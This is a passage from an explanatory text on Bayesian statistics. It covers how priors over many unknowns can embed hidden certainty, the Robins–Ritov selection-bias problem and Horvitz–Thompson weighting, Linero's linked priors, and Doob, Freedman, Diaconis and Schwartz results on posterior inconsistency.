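A realistic joint prior over thousands of unknowns is very hard to write down, so the sound advice to use a prior she actually believes is hard for the analyst to follow. In practice, she therefore gets little protection from the estimator being right on average over its prior.

### When the data are enough

More data help if they are about the same unknowns. If the pharmacologist's colleague keeps flat priors and measures each of his 1,000 compounds n times, the upward bias in the sum of squares falls from 2,000 to 2,000/n. The posterior standard deviation falls too, though more slowly.

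| Measurements per compound | Posterior mean (truth 1,000) | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from the truth in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 21 | 9 |
| 100 | 1,020 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2.0 | 1 |

With 100 measurements per compound, the estimate is only 2% too high, which is good enough for most purposes, but the 95% interval still excludes the true value. He needs about as many measurements of each compound as there are compounds, or a million in all, to bring the error down to one posterior standard deviation. The same holds for the average effect under his original normal priors.

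In Lockhart's main example, model comparison increasingly favours a false model as the number of unknowns grows and the amount of data on each stays fixed. There are k groups with ten measurements each and noise variance 1. One model gives every group mean an independent standard normal prior, and the other fixes all the means at zero. The true means vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the second model is false, while the first allows for the truth but has a prior that is too wide. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the data, favours the false model by a factor that grows roughly as e^(k/3). This is about 20 million with 50 groups and about 10²⁹ with 200. By Lockhart's formula, the comparison favours the first model as the number of groups grows only if each group has at least 28 measurements.

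The data can also correct a hidden belief when the quantity of interest depends mainly on a few well-measured unknowns. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a smooth curve written as a sum of waves, where the contributions shrink quickly as the waves get finer. An analyst can estimate the few coarsest waves from the data and ignore the rest, since the combined effect of their biases is small.

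Even one measurement per unknown can be enough to correct the hidden belief if the model has a hyperparameter for the aggregate itself. If the colleague treats the common mean of the effects as unknown and gives it a wide prior, all 1,000 measurements inform that single number, and his posterior for the average effect centres near 1, as the pharmacologist's did for her one compound.

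## What happens when the outcome and the way data were collected get separate priors?

The pharmacologist's colleague could recover the average effect of his 1,000 compounds with a shared hyperparameter only because he had measured all of them. If he had measured only some, using the same method would have meant assuming that the measured compounds resemble the rest, and the error that arises when they don't is called selection bias.

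Suppose a pollster phones people to ask whether they support a new bus route. Half the population is old and half is young. Old people answer the phone 60% of the time, and 80% of them support the route. Young people answer 20% of the time, and 40% of them support it. True support is 60%, but support among those who answer is 70% because three quarters of them are old, which makes the selection bias 10 percentage points.

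Write β(x) for the chance that a person with characteristics x supports the route, and φ(x) for the chance that this person answers. Then

selection bias = Cov(β(X), φ(X)) / E(φ(X)).

In the poll, the covariance is 0.04 and the average chance of an answer is 0.4. With only two age groups, the pollster can remove the bias by estimating support in each group and averaging the two, because many people share each value of x. In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov asked what happens when x is so detailed that almost no two people have the same value.

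### The Robins–Ritov problem

Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, suggest thinking of 1,000 people with 100,000 characteristics each. A statistician knows each person's characteristics Xᵢ. For each person, she tosses a biased coin that lands heads (Rᵢ = 1) with probability φ(Xᵢ), and she sees the person's yes-or-no outcome Yᵢ only if the coin lands heads. She chose φ, so she knows it exactly, and it is never below some positive number δ. Given Xᵢ, the toss is independent of Yᵢ. She wants to know ψ, the share of the population whose outcome is yes. This is the population average of β(x), the probability of a yes for someone with characteristics x.

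Survey statisticians have a standard solution, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It divides each observed outcome by the chance of observing it:

ψ̂ = (1/n) × [R₁Y₁/φ(X₁) + … + R_nY_n/φ(X_n)].

A person with characteristics x contributes 1/φ(x) with probability β(x)φ(x), and otherwise 0. The average contribution is therefore β(x), whatever β is. In the poll, each old supporter who answers counts as 1.67 people and each young one as 5, which gives 60% on average. With 10,000 people and δ = 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error below 7 percentage points with at least 95% probability. The estimate can exceed 100% and can be very imprecise, though Robins and Wasserman point to improved versions.

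A Bayesian begins with the likelihood, which is a product over people of

φ(Xᵢ)^Rᵢ (1 − φ(Xᵢ))^(1−Rᵢ) × [β(Xᵢ)^Yᵢ (1 − β(Xᵢ))^(1−Yᵢ)]^Rᵢ.

The part with φ does not involve β, so it cancels when she normalizes the posterior. The known chances can then affect her conclusion only through her prior for β. If that prior ignores φ, the same observed outcomes lead to the same posterior whether everyone had an equal chance of selection or the coins strongly favoured people who would say yes. If she also treats people as exchangeable with an unknown common mean, her estimate will settle near the average among the people she observed. That estimate is right if every coin is fair, but in a poll like the one above it would be 70%, which is wrong.

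Leaving φ out of the prior seems reasonable. Ritov and colleagues imagine a university that surveys its students about their academic interests, using everything it knows about them to choose whom to ask. A statistician wants to use the survey to estimate the share of students who are firstborn. She writes down her prior after seeing the students' characteristics, and then the university tells her each student's chance of being sampled. This gives her no reason to change her beliefs about who is firstborn.

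### Two truths behind the same data

Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator that ignores φ can't be uniformly consistent, which means no sample size is large enough to guarantee a small error for every possible β and φ.

A construction by Ritov and colleagues shows why. It orders people by a single characteristic between 0 and 1 and divides that range into so many short intervals that no two sampled people are likely to fall in the same one. In each interval, φ is 3/4 in one half and 1/4 in the other, with no pattern to which half has the higher value. The construction then compares a population in which everyone has a 5/8 chance of a yes with one in which each person's chance of a yes equals φ.

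| | β = 5/8 for everyone | β = φ |
|---|---|---|
| True share of yeses | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| Chance of observing an outcome | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of observing a yes | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Share of observed yeses from halves with φ = 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/10 |

Someone who doesn't know φ can't tell which kind of half a person comes from, so the data look the same in both populations. Any estimate made without φ must be off by at least 1/16 in one of them. The last row separates the two populations only for someone who knows φ.

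The intervals get shorter as the sample grows, which is why more data never help. For any fixed β, though, a sensible posterior eventually converges to the right answer, as the blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) points out, but it may take an enormous sample. The construction also doesn't favor non-Bayesian methods when φ is unknown, because then no method can tell the populations apart. It applies to surveys or trials in which the statistician knows the selection probabilities but her posterior doesn't use them.

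If β belongs to a smooth family with few parameters, data on people with some characteristics help estimate β for people with others, and Ritov and colleagues accept that the Bayesian estimate then beats Horvitz–Thompson. But Robins and Wasserman argue that with very many characteristics, β would have to be extremely smooth for this to work, and that building that smoothness into the prior introduces a large bias of its own.

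### A hidden prior against selection bias

Robins and Ritov judged Bayesian estimates by how they perform across all possible truths, which a Bayesian may not care about. Linero raises the objection in Bayesian terms by asking what the prior implies about selection bias. Analysts usually give the outcome model and the selection model independent priors. Li, Ding and Mealli (2022), in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, say that this is mainly for convenience and can look harmless.

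Suppose doctors choose the dose A of a drug after looking at P measurements of each patient, and a researcher wants to know the effect γ of one extra unit. She assumes

A = φ₁X₁ + … + φ_PX_P + noise,

Y(a) = β₁X₁ + … + β_PX_P + γa + noise,

where Y(a) is the patient's outcome at dose a. If sicker patients get higher doses, the drug will look worse than it is. Let Δ(a) be the average outcome at dose a among patients whose doctors chose that dose, minus the average if everyone received it. Linero's first proposition gives a formula for this bias. For uncorrelated measurements with variance 1, and dose noise with variance σ², it is

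Δ(a) = a × (β₁φ₁ + … + β_Pφ_P) / (σ² + φ₁² + … + φ_P²).

Two long, independent lists with mean zero are nearly at right angles, so the numerator is small compared with the denominator. His second proposition makes this precise. If all the coefficients have independent normal priors with mean zero, then for large P the bias is approximately

Δ(a) ~ Normal(0, c/P),

where c is a² times the ratio of the prior variance of the β's to that of the φ's. (Correlation between the measurements changes c.) With equal variances and a dose of 1, the prior standard deviation of the bias is about 0.1 for 100 measurements and 0.03 for 1,000.

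This belief is strange because the definition of Δ(a) doesn't involve the measurements. A researcher usually records more about her patients because she is worried about selection bias, yet every measurement she adds concentrates the prior more tightly around no selection bias. Dividing the prior variance of each coefficient by P, which kept R² from approaching 1 in the regression on exam grades, doesn't solve the problem. If σ² is 1 and every coefficient has prior variance 1/P, the standard deviation of Δ(1) is about 1/(2√P), which is even smaller.

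Sparse priors have the same defect. A spike-and-slab prior makes each coefficient exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution. Suppose there are 200 uncorrelated measurements, and the researcher expects five to affect the dose and five to affect the outcome. If the priors are independent, there is an 88% probability that no measurement affects both, so she is 88% sure that the selection bias is exactly zero.

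Flexible models have the same problem. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) build a function by adding up many small decision trees. For missing outcomes like those in the poll, Linero drew β(x) and a transformed φ(x) from independent BART priors. The spread of the implied selection bias fell substantially as he increased the number of covariates (measured characteristics such as age) from one to 10 and then 50. For a Gaussian process with the most common covariance function, he proved that the prior variance of the bias can fall exponentially with the number of covariates, whatever φ is.

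The priors in these examples are not centred on any particular relationship between β and φ. Robins and Wasserman note that an analyst can hold independent priors and still be certain that β and φ are positively correlated, for instance because she expects both to rise with age. Her prior on selection bias would then concentrate around a positive value rather than zero, but she would be just as sure about the size of the bias.

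### How much data it takes

Linero's theorem shows that when the number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of patients, the error in the estimated effect is of the same order as the selection bias. Li and colleagues summarise this result more broadly than the theorem supports, saying that no amount of data would overcome such a prior.

His formula also shows how slowly the error shrinks when the number of measurements stays fixed. Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated measurements, the true effect of the drug is 2, and the selection bias is −1 per unit of dose. A researcher who ignored the measurements and compared patients on different doses would estimate the effect as 1. The table gives the results for a researcher who adjusts for all 1,000 measurements, using independent priors with variance 1/1,000 for the β's and a flat prior for the effect.

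| Patients | Estimated effect (truth 2) | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.98 | 0.003 |

With 200 patients, adjusting for everything removes only 5% of the bias. The prior shrinks the β's towards zero, so the model attributes to the drug most of what the measurements should explain. With 10,000 patients, the estimate is much closer but still 18 posterior standard deviations from the truth. Widening the prior variance to 5/1,000, which matches these β's better, would bring that estimate to 1.96, but it would make almost no difference with 200 patients.

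### Linking the outcome to the selection

Linero's main remedy centres the prior for each βⱼ on ωφⱼ instead of zero. The new parameter ω is unknown and has a flat prior. The two lists of coefficients can now point in similar directions, and the selection bias depends mostly on ω. Because ω is a single number, its prior stays as wide as the researcher wants, no matter how many measurements she adds.

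This is equivalent to adding each patient's predicted dose, based on the measurements, to the outcome model as another predictor. In practice, Linero first estimates the predicted dose and then includes that estimate in the outcome model. He compared the two approaches in simulations with 200 patients, 1,000 measurements and a true effect of 2. The table shows how often the 95% posterior intervals contained the true effect, and the root mean squared error.

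| Size of selection bias | Separate priors: coverage | Separate priors: error | Linked prior: coverage | Linked prior: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.08 | 95% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 0.25 | 95% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.96 | 96% | 0.11 |

Separate priors were more accurate when there was no selection bias, as one would expect from a prior that assumes none. The gain was small compared with the loss in the other two cases.

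For spike-and-slab priors, Linero tried a simpler link by putting every variable that appears to affect the exposure (the dose, in the drug example) into the outcome model as well. With 200 observations and 200 variables, coverage under separate priors was between 65% and 77% in the three settings where the outcome depended on the variables that affected the exposure. With the link, it was 93% or 94%. When the two sets of variables were independent, both methods had good coverage, but the link raised the error from 0.04 to 0.07.

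When the exposure is binary, such as receiving a treatment or not, the corresponding predictor is the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given a person's covariates. Linero adds a flexible function of this score to a Gaussian process for the outcome. Because the function takes only one input, its relationship with the score doesn't weaken as covariates are added. In a simulation with 250 people, an ordinary Gaussian process did well with five covariates but failed completely with 20, while versions that included the score continued to do well. The simulation assumed that the analyst knew the scores exactly, which is realistic for a designed experiment but not for most medical records.

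Li and colleagues report that statisticians disagree about how to use the propensity score in a Bayesian analysis. One objection is that the outcome model describes how the drug works in patients, which arguably has nothing to do with how doctors assign it. This objection loses some force because a prior describes what the researcher knows, and doctors choose doses partly according to how they expect patients to fare. If a blood test strongly influences the dose, that is evidence that the test result matters for the outcome too. This reply doesn't work for the student survey, because the university's reasons for sampling had nothing to do with birth order.

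Fitting both models jointly creates a more practical difficulty, which Li and colleagues call feedback. If the outcome model is wrong, its errors distort the estimated propensity scores, which no longer balance the groups. Estimating the scores first and plugging them in avoids this, but may understate the uncertainty. Linero answers that his version is still a proper Bayesian analysis, because it amounts to a prior for the outcome coefficients that depends on the observed doses and measurements.

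### When correlated covariates protect

As with angles, the prior on the selection bias is much wider if a few underlying factors account for nearly all the variation in the measurements. The data also do more to correct it. With five factors and no other variation, a regression on 1,000 measurements amounts to a regression on five variables, so 200 patients are plenty, even if the researcher doesn't know the factors exist.

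The protection is weaker for flexible models. Linero simulated 300 people whose covariates lay close to a curve, so that a single hidden number nearly determined all of a person's covariates. With 10 covariates, separate priors did better the closer the covariates lay to the curve, but never as well as the linked prior. With 200 covariates, separate priors also improved closer to the curve, but not enough to be usable, and they were overconfident at every distance. The linked prior was also inaccurate when the covariates lay too far from the curve, but its posterior standard deviation was then large, so an analyst would have known not to trust the estimate.

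### Is it still Bayesian to use the selection chances?

Defenders of the Bayesian approach have found several ways to use φ. *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem* (Harmeling and Toussaint, 2007) extends the model of how the data arose and derives estimators that use the known chances and are very similar to Horvitz–Thompson. In *On an Example of Larry Wasserman*, the economist Christopher Sims proposed replacing each person's data with the single number RᵢYᵢ/φ(Xᵢ) and modelling that, which gives a posterior that closely follows the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Sims also argued that the data fail to inform the original posterior only because the prior doesn't make β smooth, although he was discussing a low-dimensional version of the problem.

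Robins and Wasserman agree that Sims's method works but call it "frequentist pursuit". They find it odd for a Bayesian to throw away data and see little point in designing a prior to reproduce an answer that a one-line formula already gives.

Ritov and colleagues built such a prior themselves to see what it would cost. They make the expected chance of a yes for person i equal to

e^(κ/φᵢ) / (1 + e^(κ/φᵢ)),

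where κ is a hyperparameter. Fitting κ to the data balances the observed outcomes against their expected values, with each person weighted by 1/φᵢ. Those are the Horvitz–Thompson weights, so the estimate of the overall share comes out nearly the same. But the same posterior can be wrong about other quantities even with unlimited data, including the share of yeses among people with a high chance of selection. It is a good prior for one question, and nobody would hold it as a belief about the population.

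*On that example of Robins and Ritov* instead leaves the prior unchanged. It argues that a posterior describes the model's parameters, and that an analyst always needs outside information, such as the known selection chances, to connect them to a population. The post starts from independent normal priors on the means of many small groups, uses the posterior to simulate new surveys with the same selection chances, and arrives at an estimate close to Horvitz–Thompson. The correction comes from replacing the number of people sampled in each group with the number observed divided by φ, a step taken from survey sampling rather than from Bayes' rule. The match is close only if the prior is wide, because a prior with variance 1 would halve the contribution of a group with one observation. The post also says that the task did not require Bayesian methods.

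Weighting can also go badly wrong. In 2026 Datta and Polson re-examined the weaknesses of weighted estimators and possible Bayesian remedies, using the Robins–Ritov problem and an older example by the statistician Debabrata Basu. In Basu's example, a circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. He picks Sambo, who is of average size, with probability 99/100, and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. If he weighs Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's weight. If he weighs Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is unbiased but useless here, whereas the related Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights, gives a sensible 50 times the weight of the chosen elephant. The Robins–Ritov problem limits the weights by keeping every selection probability above δ, so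 the case for Horvitz–Thompson there depends on δ not being tiny.

### Independent causes, correlated results

A Bayesian can also deny that the problem matters in practice. Harmeling and Toussaint point out that Robins and Ritov demand good performance for every possible pair of β and φ. In one of their experiments, Harmeling and Toussaint chose the two independently, which made an accidental correlation very unlikely. A Bayesian could similarly argue that if biology determines the outcome and a budget determines who gets measured, there is little reason to expect the two to be related.

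Ritov and colleagues reply that two independent processes can still produce strongly correlated values. Their example is a pair of random walks, in which each value equals the one before it plus an independent random step. The correlation between two independent walks is zero on average, but in any particular pair it is usually far from zero. Its standard deviation is about 0.49 however long the walks are, compared with 0.03 for two lists of 1,000 independent values. A walk tends to drift, often spending one long stretch high and another low, so two independent walks will look related, positively or negatively.

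Many real quantities behave like this. Support for a bus route and people's willingness to answer the phone may both vary gradually across a city, for separate reasons. The unrelated pictures of the gas jet and the spine are another example.

The reply shows that independent causes don't guarantee a negligible correlation, but it isn't an objection to every Bayesian analysis. An analyst who knew how the city was laid out could use priors under which neighbouring streets are alike. Her prior on selection bias would then be wide, for the same reason that the correlation between two walks varies widely, and she could use people's answers to learn about neighbours who didn't respond. The difficulty remains when she doesn't know which people are alike. Ritov and colleagues have this case in mind when they describe people as points in a large network whose links are hidden.

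Ritov gave a concrete version in 2025. A researcher has records of two patients from each of many hospitals and wants to know how strongly a treatment variable affects an outcome. The hospitals differ in ways she can't measure, but subtracting one patient's record from the other's cancels those differences. For some hospitals the second record is missing, for reasons related to the size of the local population. She isn't told which hospital is which, to protect privacy, so she has no grounds for linking the missing records to the quality of care. A cautious frequentist would use only the complete pairs. A Bayesian who assumes independence also uses the unpaired patients to learn how hospitals vary, which makes her estimate more precise if the assumption is right. But if hospitals with missing records differ even slightly from the others, contrary to what she sincerely assumed, the unpaired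 patients can bias her estimate.

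## Can a prior that rules nothing out still lead to the wrong answer with unlimited data?

A prior that gives some probability to the neighbourhood of every possible truth can still lead to the wrong answer with unlimited data. Such a prior guarantees that the posterior converges on the truth for a die with six faces, but not for a die with infinitely many. Many of the failures described so far arose because there were too many unknowns for the data, and several of them shrank as the data grew. This failure can persist as the sample grows even though, unlike in the Robins–Ritov problem, the truth stays fixed.

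### Doob's theorem

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution in the model. Joseph Doob proved in the late 1940s that, under mild technical conditions, the posterior is consistent for every true distribution outside some set to which the prior gives probability zero. Kleijn (2016) states this result in modern form in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*.

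The proof uses the fact that, before seeing the data, any Bayesian expects her later probability for a claim to equal her present one on average. Her probabilities must therefore converge as data accumulate. Since unlimited data identify the true distribution, they converge to one for true claims and zero for false ones. This holds with probability one under her own prior, so the proof does not cover truths to which that prior gives zero probability.

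Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, shows how a prior that rules nothing out can fail with a single unknown θ between 1 and 2. If θ is exactly 1, the data are uniform between 0 and 1. For any larger θ, they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. An analyst uses a flat prior, and the true value is θ = 1. All her data therefore lie below 1, and the likelihood of any larger θ is (θ/2)ⁿ, which is highest near 2. Her posterior mean is 1.98 after 100 observations and approaches 2 as the data accumulate. Her prior gave positive probability to every interval around the true value, but values of θ just above 1 predict data that extend almost to 2. Prior probability on nearby values helps only if those values make predictions close to those of the true value. If she had put half her prior probability on θ = 1 exactly, the odds in its favour after 100 observations would be about 50 to 1.

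In smooth models with few unknowns, the exceptional set rarely matters, because the posterior is consistent at every true value in the prior's support. A value is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. David Freedman thought Doob's theorem completely satisfactory when a known random mechanism selects the true value. But an analyst who picks a prior for convenience needs to know which true values the theorem doesn't cover.

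### A die with infinitely many faces

Freedman's 1963 paper *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* shows that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true distribution exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. But for any true distribution that uses infinitely many outcomes, and any wrong distribution, there is a prior that meets this condition and still has a posterior that converges to the wrong distribution.

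Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, recount an example in which the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, so that outcome k has probability (1/4)(3/4)^(k−1). The posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. A simplified prior with the same two distributions shows how this can happen:

1. Put half the prior probability on the wrong distribution.
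2. For each k, cut the true distribution off after outcome k and rescale it so that its total is one.
3. Divide the other half of the prior probability among these cut-off distributions, in proportion to exp(−e^k).

The cut-off distributions get arbitrarily close to the truth as k grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But a single outcome above k rules out the distribution that stops at k. In 100 observations, the largest outcome is typically about 18, and the cut-off distributions that allow an outcome that large have a combined prior probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 28 million. The wrong distribution fits the data worse than the truth by a factor of only about 10⁹⁵, so it gets almost all the posterior probability. More data favour it even more strongly, because the exponent in the prior probability grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number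 of observations, while the exponent in the factor for fit grows only as n.

Freedman attributes this failure to prejudice about the tails. At any stage, the data cover a finite number of outcomes, but the posterior must cover all possible ones. Whoever chose the prior built the strong belief about the tail into it. The belief does not come from concentration, since no large set of independent unknowns is averaging out.

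In 1965 Freedman proved that such failures are typical in a topological sense. The pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a set of the first category, the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because a set of the first category can still have probability one under a given prior. Kleijn says these results convinced many people that Bayesian methods were unfit for nonparametric problems, though the only justified conclusion was that Doob's theorem lacks a condition.

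Some priors for the infinite die are consistent at every truth. One way to build such a prior is to start with a stick of length one, break off a random share for the first outcome, then a random share of what remains for the second, and so on. This works if the shares are independent and suitably spread out. Diaconis and Freedman add that an analyst can choose her joint prior for the first thousand outcomes almost freely and use stick-breaking only for the rest. She can therefore approximate any prior by one that is consistent everywhere.

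A small change can also make a consistent prior inconsistent. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that mixing the prior with a point mass on a single distribution can have this effect. Priors with a point mass are common in hypothesis testing, where the point mass represents the hypothesis under test, whereas Bayesians had dismissed the 1963 prior as one that nobody would use.

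### An unknown centre and an unknown error shape

Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example uses a prior that practising Bayesians had proposed. A surveyor measures a length many times, and each measurement is the true length θ plus an error. She knows the errors are symmetric around zero but doesn't know the shape of their distribution. She gives θ a standard normal prior, in suitable units, and the error distribution a Dirichlet process prior.

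A Dirichlet process is a prior over whole distributions. The analyst chooses a base shape and a positive number α, called the concentration parameter, which is unrelated to concentration in high dimensions. If the line is divided into finitely many pieces, their probabilities have a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are α times the base shape's probabilities for those pieces. After n draws from the unknown distribution, the next draw is a fresh value from the base shape with probability α/(α + n), and otherwise it repeats one of the earlier draws, chosen at random.

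The surveyor uses a Cauchy base shape and makes the process symmetric. With α = 1, her prior for the share of errors between −1 and 1 covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so she seems to have left the shape open. The outcome depends on her measurements never repeating.

1. Under the Dirichlet process, values that never repeat must all be fresh draws from the base shape. For any candidate θ, the likelihood of the errors is therefore proportional to a product of Cauchy densities. (Symmetry adds a term based on the midpoints of pairs of measurements, but for some truths this term is negligible.)
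2. Her posterior for θ is thus almost the same as that of someone who is certain that the errors are Cauchy.
3. Suppose the true length is 0 and every error is close to either 2 or −2. A Cauchy distribution fits such data best with its peak near one of the two clusters and the other cluster in its heavy tail. The best-fitting centres are 1.73 and −1.73. With 50 errors on each side, each of these is about 5 billion times as likely as the true centre.
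4. The side with more errors wins. Each extra error near 2 multiplies the odds of 1.73 against −1.73 by about 14. Among 100 errors, one side typically leads by around ten, so she becomes almost certain of a wrong answer. As she takes more measurements, the lead occasionally changes sides and her estimate jumps.

Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two clusters into a density with three peaks, the highest at the true centre. They show that in large samples the Bayes estimate is close to some wrong value γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half. They give the full proof in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986). The plain average and the median of the measurements both converge to the true centre.

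The failure occurs because every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete. With α = 1, the surveyor's prior probability that 100 errors all differ in size is 1/100!, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. Her data contradict this belief immediately, but the prior puts no probability on continuous distributions, so the posterior can't shift to one. In a discussion printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, the statistician Andrew Barron made a closely related criticism. He called the Dirichlet a poor choice of prior here because it gives such data exponentially less probability than any model of independent draws does. The failure isn't due to concentration, because the example doesn't combine many independent vague beliefs, but the surveyor still ends up with the same kind of hidden certainty.

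Critics objected that the prior gives all its probability to discrete distributions, which exclude the three-peaked density. Diaconis and Freedman replied that the prior still gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that density. They added that anyone can find, after the fact, some feature that separates a true distribution that causes trouble from the distributions a prior favours. The failure does require an unusual error density. They argue that the estimate is consistent whenever the error density rises steadily to a single peak and then falls.

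Like Ritov and colleagues, they do not object to someone who really believes her prior, but they warn analysts who choose one for mathematical convenience. In problems with many unknowns, they write, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

### Regression with a growing list of covariates

Suppose each patient in a study has an endless list of yes-or-no characteristics, and the average response is an unknown function of them. In Model 0, none of the characteristics matter. In Model k, only the first k matter, so there are 2^k unknown averages, one for each pattern of those k characteristics. An analyst gives every model positive prior weight and the averages within each model independent priors. The study has N = 2ⁿ patients, one for each pattern of the first n characteristics, so Model n is saturated, meaning it has a separate unknown average for every patient.

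*Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) analyses responses with normal noise of variance 1. If the averages have independent standard normal priors, the posterior is consistent for every square-integrable function. If only finitely many characteristics matter, and the smallest correct model has positive prior weight, the posterior also concentrates on that model. With flat priors, the posterior is inconsistent for every function unless the weights of the larger models fall much faster than 1/2^k or even 1/k!.

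This happens because the saturated model predicts the data better than the true model does. Under a flat prior with density 1, the saturated model gives every response a predictive density of 1, while the true model gives responses a typical density of 1/√(2πe), or 0.24. The saturated model's predictive density is therefore higher by a factor of about 4.1 per patient, or 10⁶³¹ for 1,024 patients. The posterior ends up on models with at most 16 patients per unknown, where it stays too spread out to converge.

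A flat prior has no natural scale, so the density of 1 is arbitrary. If it were 0.1, the saturated model would lose a factor of 2.4 per patient instead. The inconsistency therefore comes from comparing improper priors across models with different numbers of unknowns, not from concentration. Under standard normal priors, the saturated model predicts responses with variance 2. If the true function is zero, the responses have variance 1, and with 1,024 patients this mismatch typically favors model 0 by a factor of around 10⁴⁰.

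Concentration does explain an earlier result of theirs, for yes-or-no responses. Each unknown is now a probability with an independent flat prior between 0 and 1, which is proper. The posterior is consistent unless the true function gives every patient a 50% chance of a yes. In that case, it is inconsistent if the weights fall slowly.

With 1,024 patients, the saturated model has 1,024 independent flat priors, which together make it nearly certain in advance that about half the responses will be yes, as in the ecologist's example with 1,000 species. Model 0 has a single flat prior and gives every total equal probability. When the truth is a fair coin, the saturated model assigns the data about 25 times the probability that model 0 does, because its implied prior on the total is correct, even though it is wrong about every individual patient. This ratio grows as the square root of the number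 of patients. With prior weights of 1/(k + 1)² on model k, the odds of the saturated model and all larger ones against model 0 are 2.4 to 1 with 1,024 patients and about 40 to 1 with a million. With weights of 1/2^k, the odds are well below one and keep falling as patients are added.

### Counting groups

The Dirichlet process is also a popular way to sort data into groups. For example, a biologist might measure the beaks of 1,000 birds that may belong to several species. In a Dirichlet process mixture, each bird has an underlying mean drawn from a Dirichlet process, and birds with the same mean form a group. The measurements are normally distributed around the group mean. Because the number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance, many analysts estimate it from the posterior.

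Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved in 2013 that unlimited data can lead to the wrong number of groups even in the simplest case. If all the birds come from one standard normal group and α is fixed, the posterior probability of a single group goes to zero as the sample grows.

With α = 1, the prior odds of a second group of k birds, against a single group, are about 1/k when k is small. The data barely change these odds, because some choices of the k birds improve the fit and others worsen it, and in a large sample the effect on the likelihood averages out to a factor of one. The posterior odds of a second group of some small size are therefore about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows without limit as larger k are included. The extra groups are small, however, and the estimated distribution of beak sizes still converges to the truth.

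The biologist's prior also constrains the number of groups more than it appears to. With α = 1, she expects 7.5 groups among 1,000 birds, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and gives a single group a probability of 1 in 1,000. For n birds, the expected number is roughly α ln n, with a standard deviation of about √(α ln n). The number of groups divided by ln n therefore concentrates slowly around α as n grows.

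Putting a prior on α weakens this belief, as putting one on β did in the neuroscientist's entropy estimate. If α has an exponential prior with mean 1, the prior probability of a single group among 1,000 birds rises to about 12%. When the data show few groups, the posterior for α moves towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/ln n, and spurious groups become less probable. Filippo Ascolani and colleagues proved in 2022 that a prior on α can make inference about the number of groups consistent, though only for a certain class of finite mixtures. An analyst who believes the number of groups is finite can also put a prior directly on that number.

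### How much prior probability near the truth is enough

Schwartz found the condition that Doob's theorem lacks. It measures how far a distribution P is from the truth P₀ by K(P₀, P), the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that the neuroscientist could use to compare two tables, with densities in place of probabilities when the data are continuous. This is the rate at which data from P₀ count against P. Schwartz's theorem says that the posterior probability of a neighbourhood of the truth goes to one if

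- the prior gives positive probability to the distributions with K(P₀, P) < δ, for every δ > 0, and
- some statistical test can reliably tell the truth from all the distributions outside the neighbourhood.

After n observations, a distribution at divergence δ from the truth has a likelihood about e^(−nδ) times that of the truth. Because the prior gives some probability to arbitrarily small δ, the prior-weighted total of these ratios near the truth shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The test guarantees that the total outside the neighbourhood shrinks exponentially, so the posterior probability of the distributions there goes to zero.

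The simplified prior for the infinite die violates the first condition. Every cut-off distribution gives probability zero to outcomes that occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite, while that of the wrong geometric distribution is only 2.2. The surveyor's prior violates it too, since the divergence between a discrete distribution and a continuous one is infinite. But the condition isn't necessary for consistency. In Kleijn's example, the data are spread over an interval of known width and unknown location. Shifting the interval by any amount makes the divergence infinite, yet the posterior is consistent.

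Later theorems, by Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart among others, also give the rate at which the posterior approaches the truth. Roughly, the posterior comes within a distance ε of the truth after n observations if the model is not too complex and the prior gives probability at least e^(−nε²) to distributions within that distance. With d unknowns, that prior probability is usually of order ε^d or smaller, so n must be large compared with d. Freedman similarly concluded in 1999 that data swamp the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters.

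These theorems show when a concentrated prior can cause lasting error. The ecologist's flat priors on 1,000 species give a probability below 10⁻¹¹¹ to an average occupancy above 70%. That probability is still positive, so if the number of species stays fixed, enough visits to each will correct her estimate. If the number of species grows in step with the number of visits, the prior's weight against a high average grows as fast as the evidence for one, and her estimate may stay wrong however much data she collects.

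### A right distribution with the wrong density

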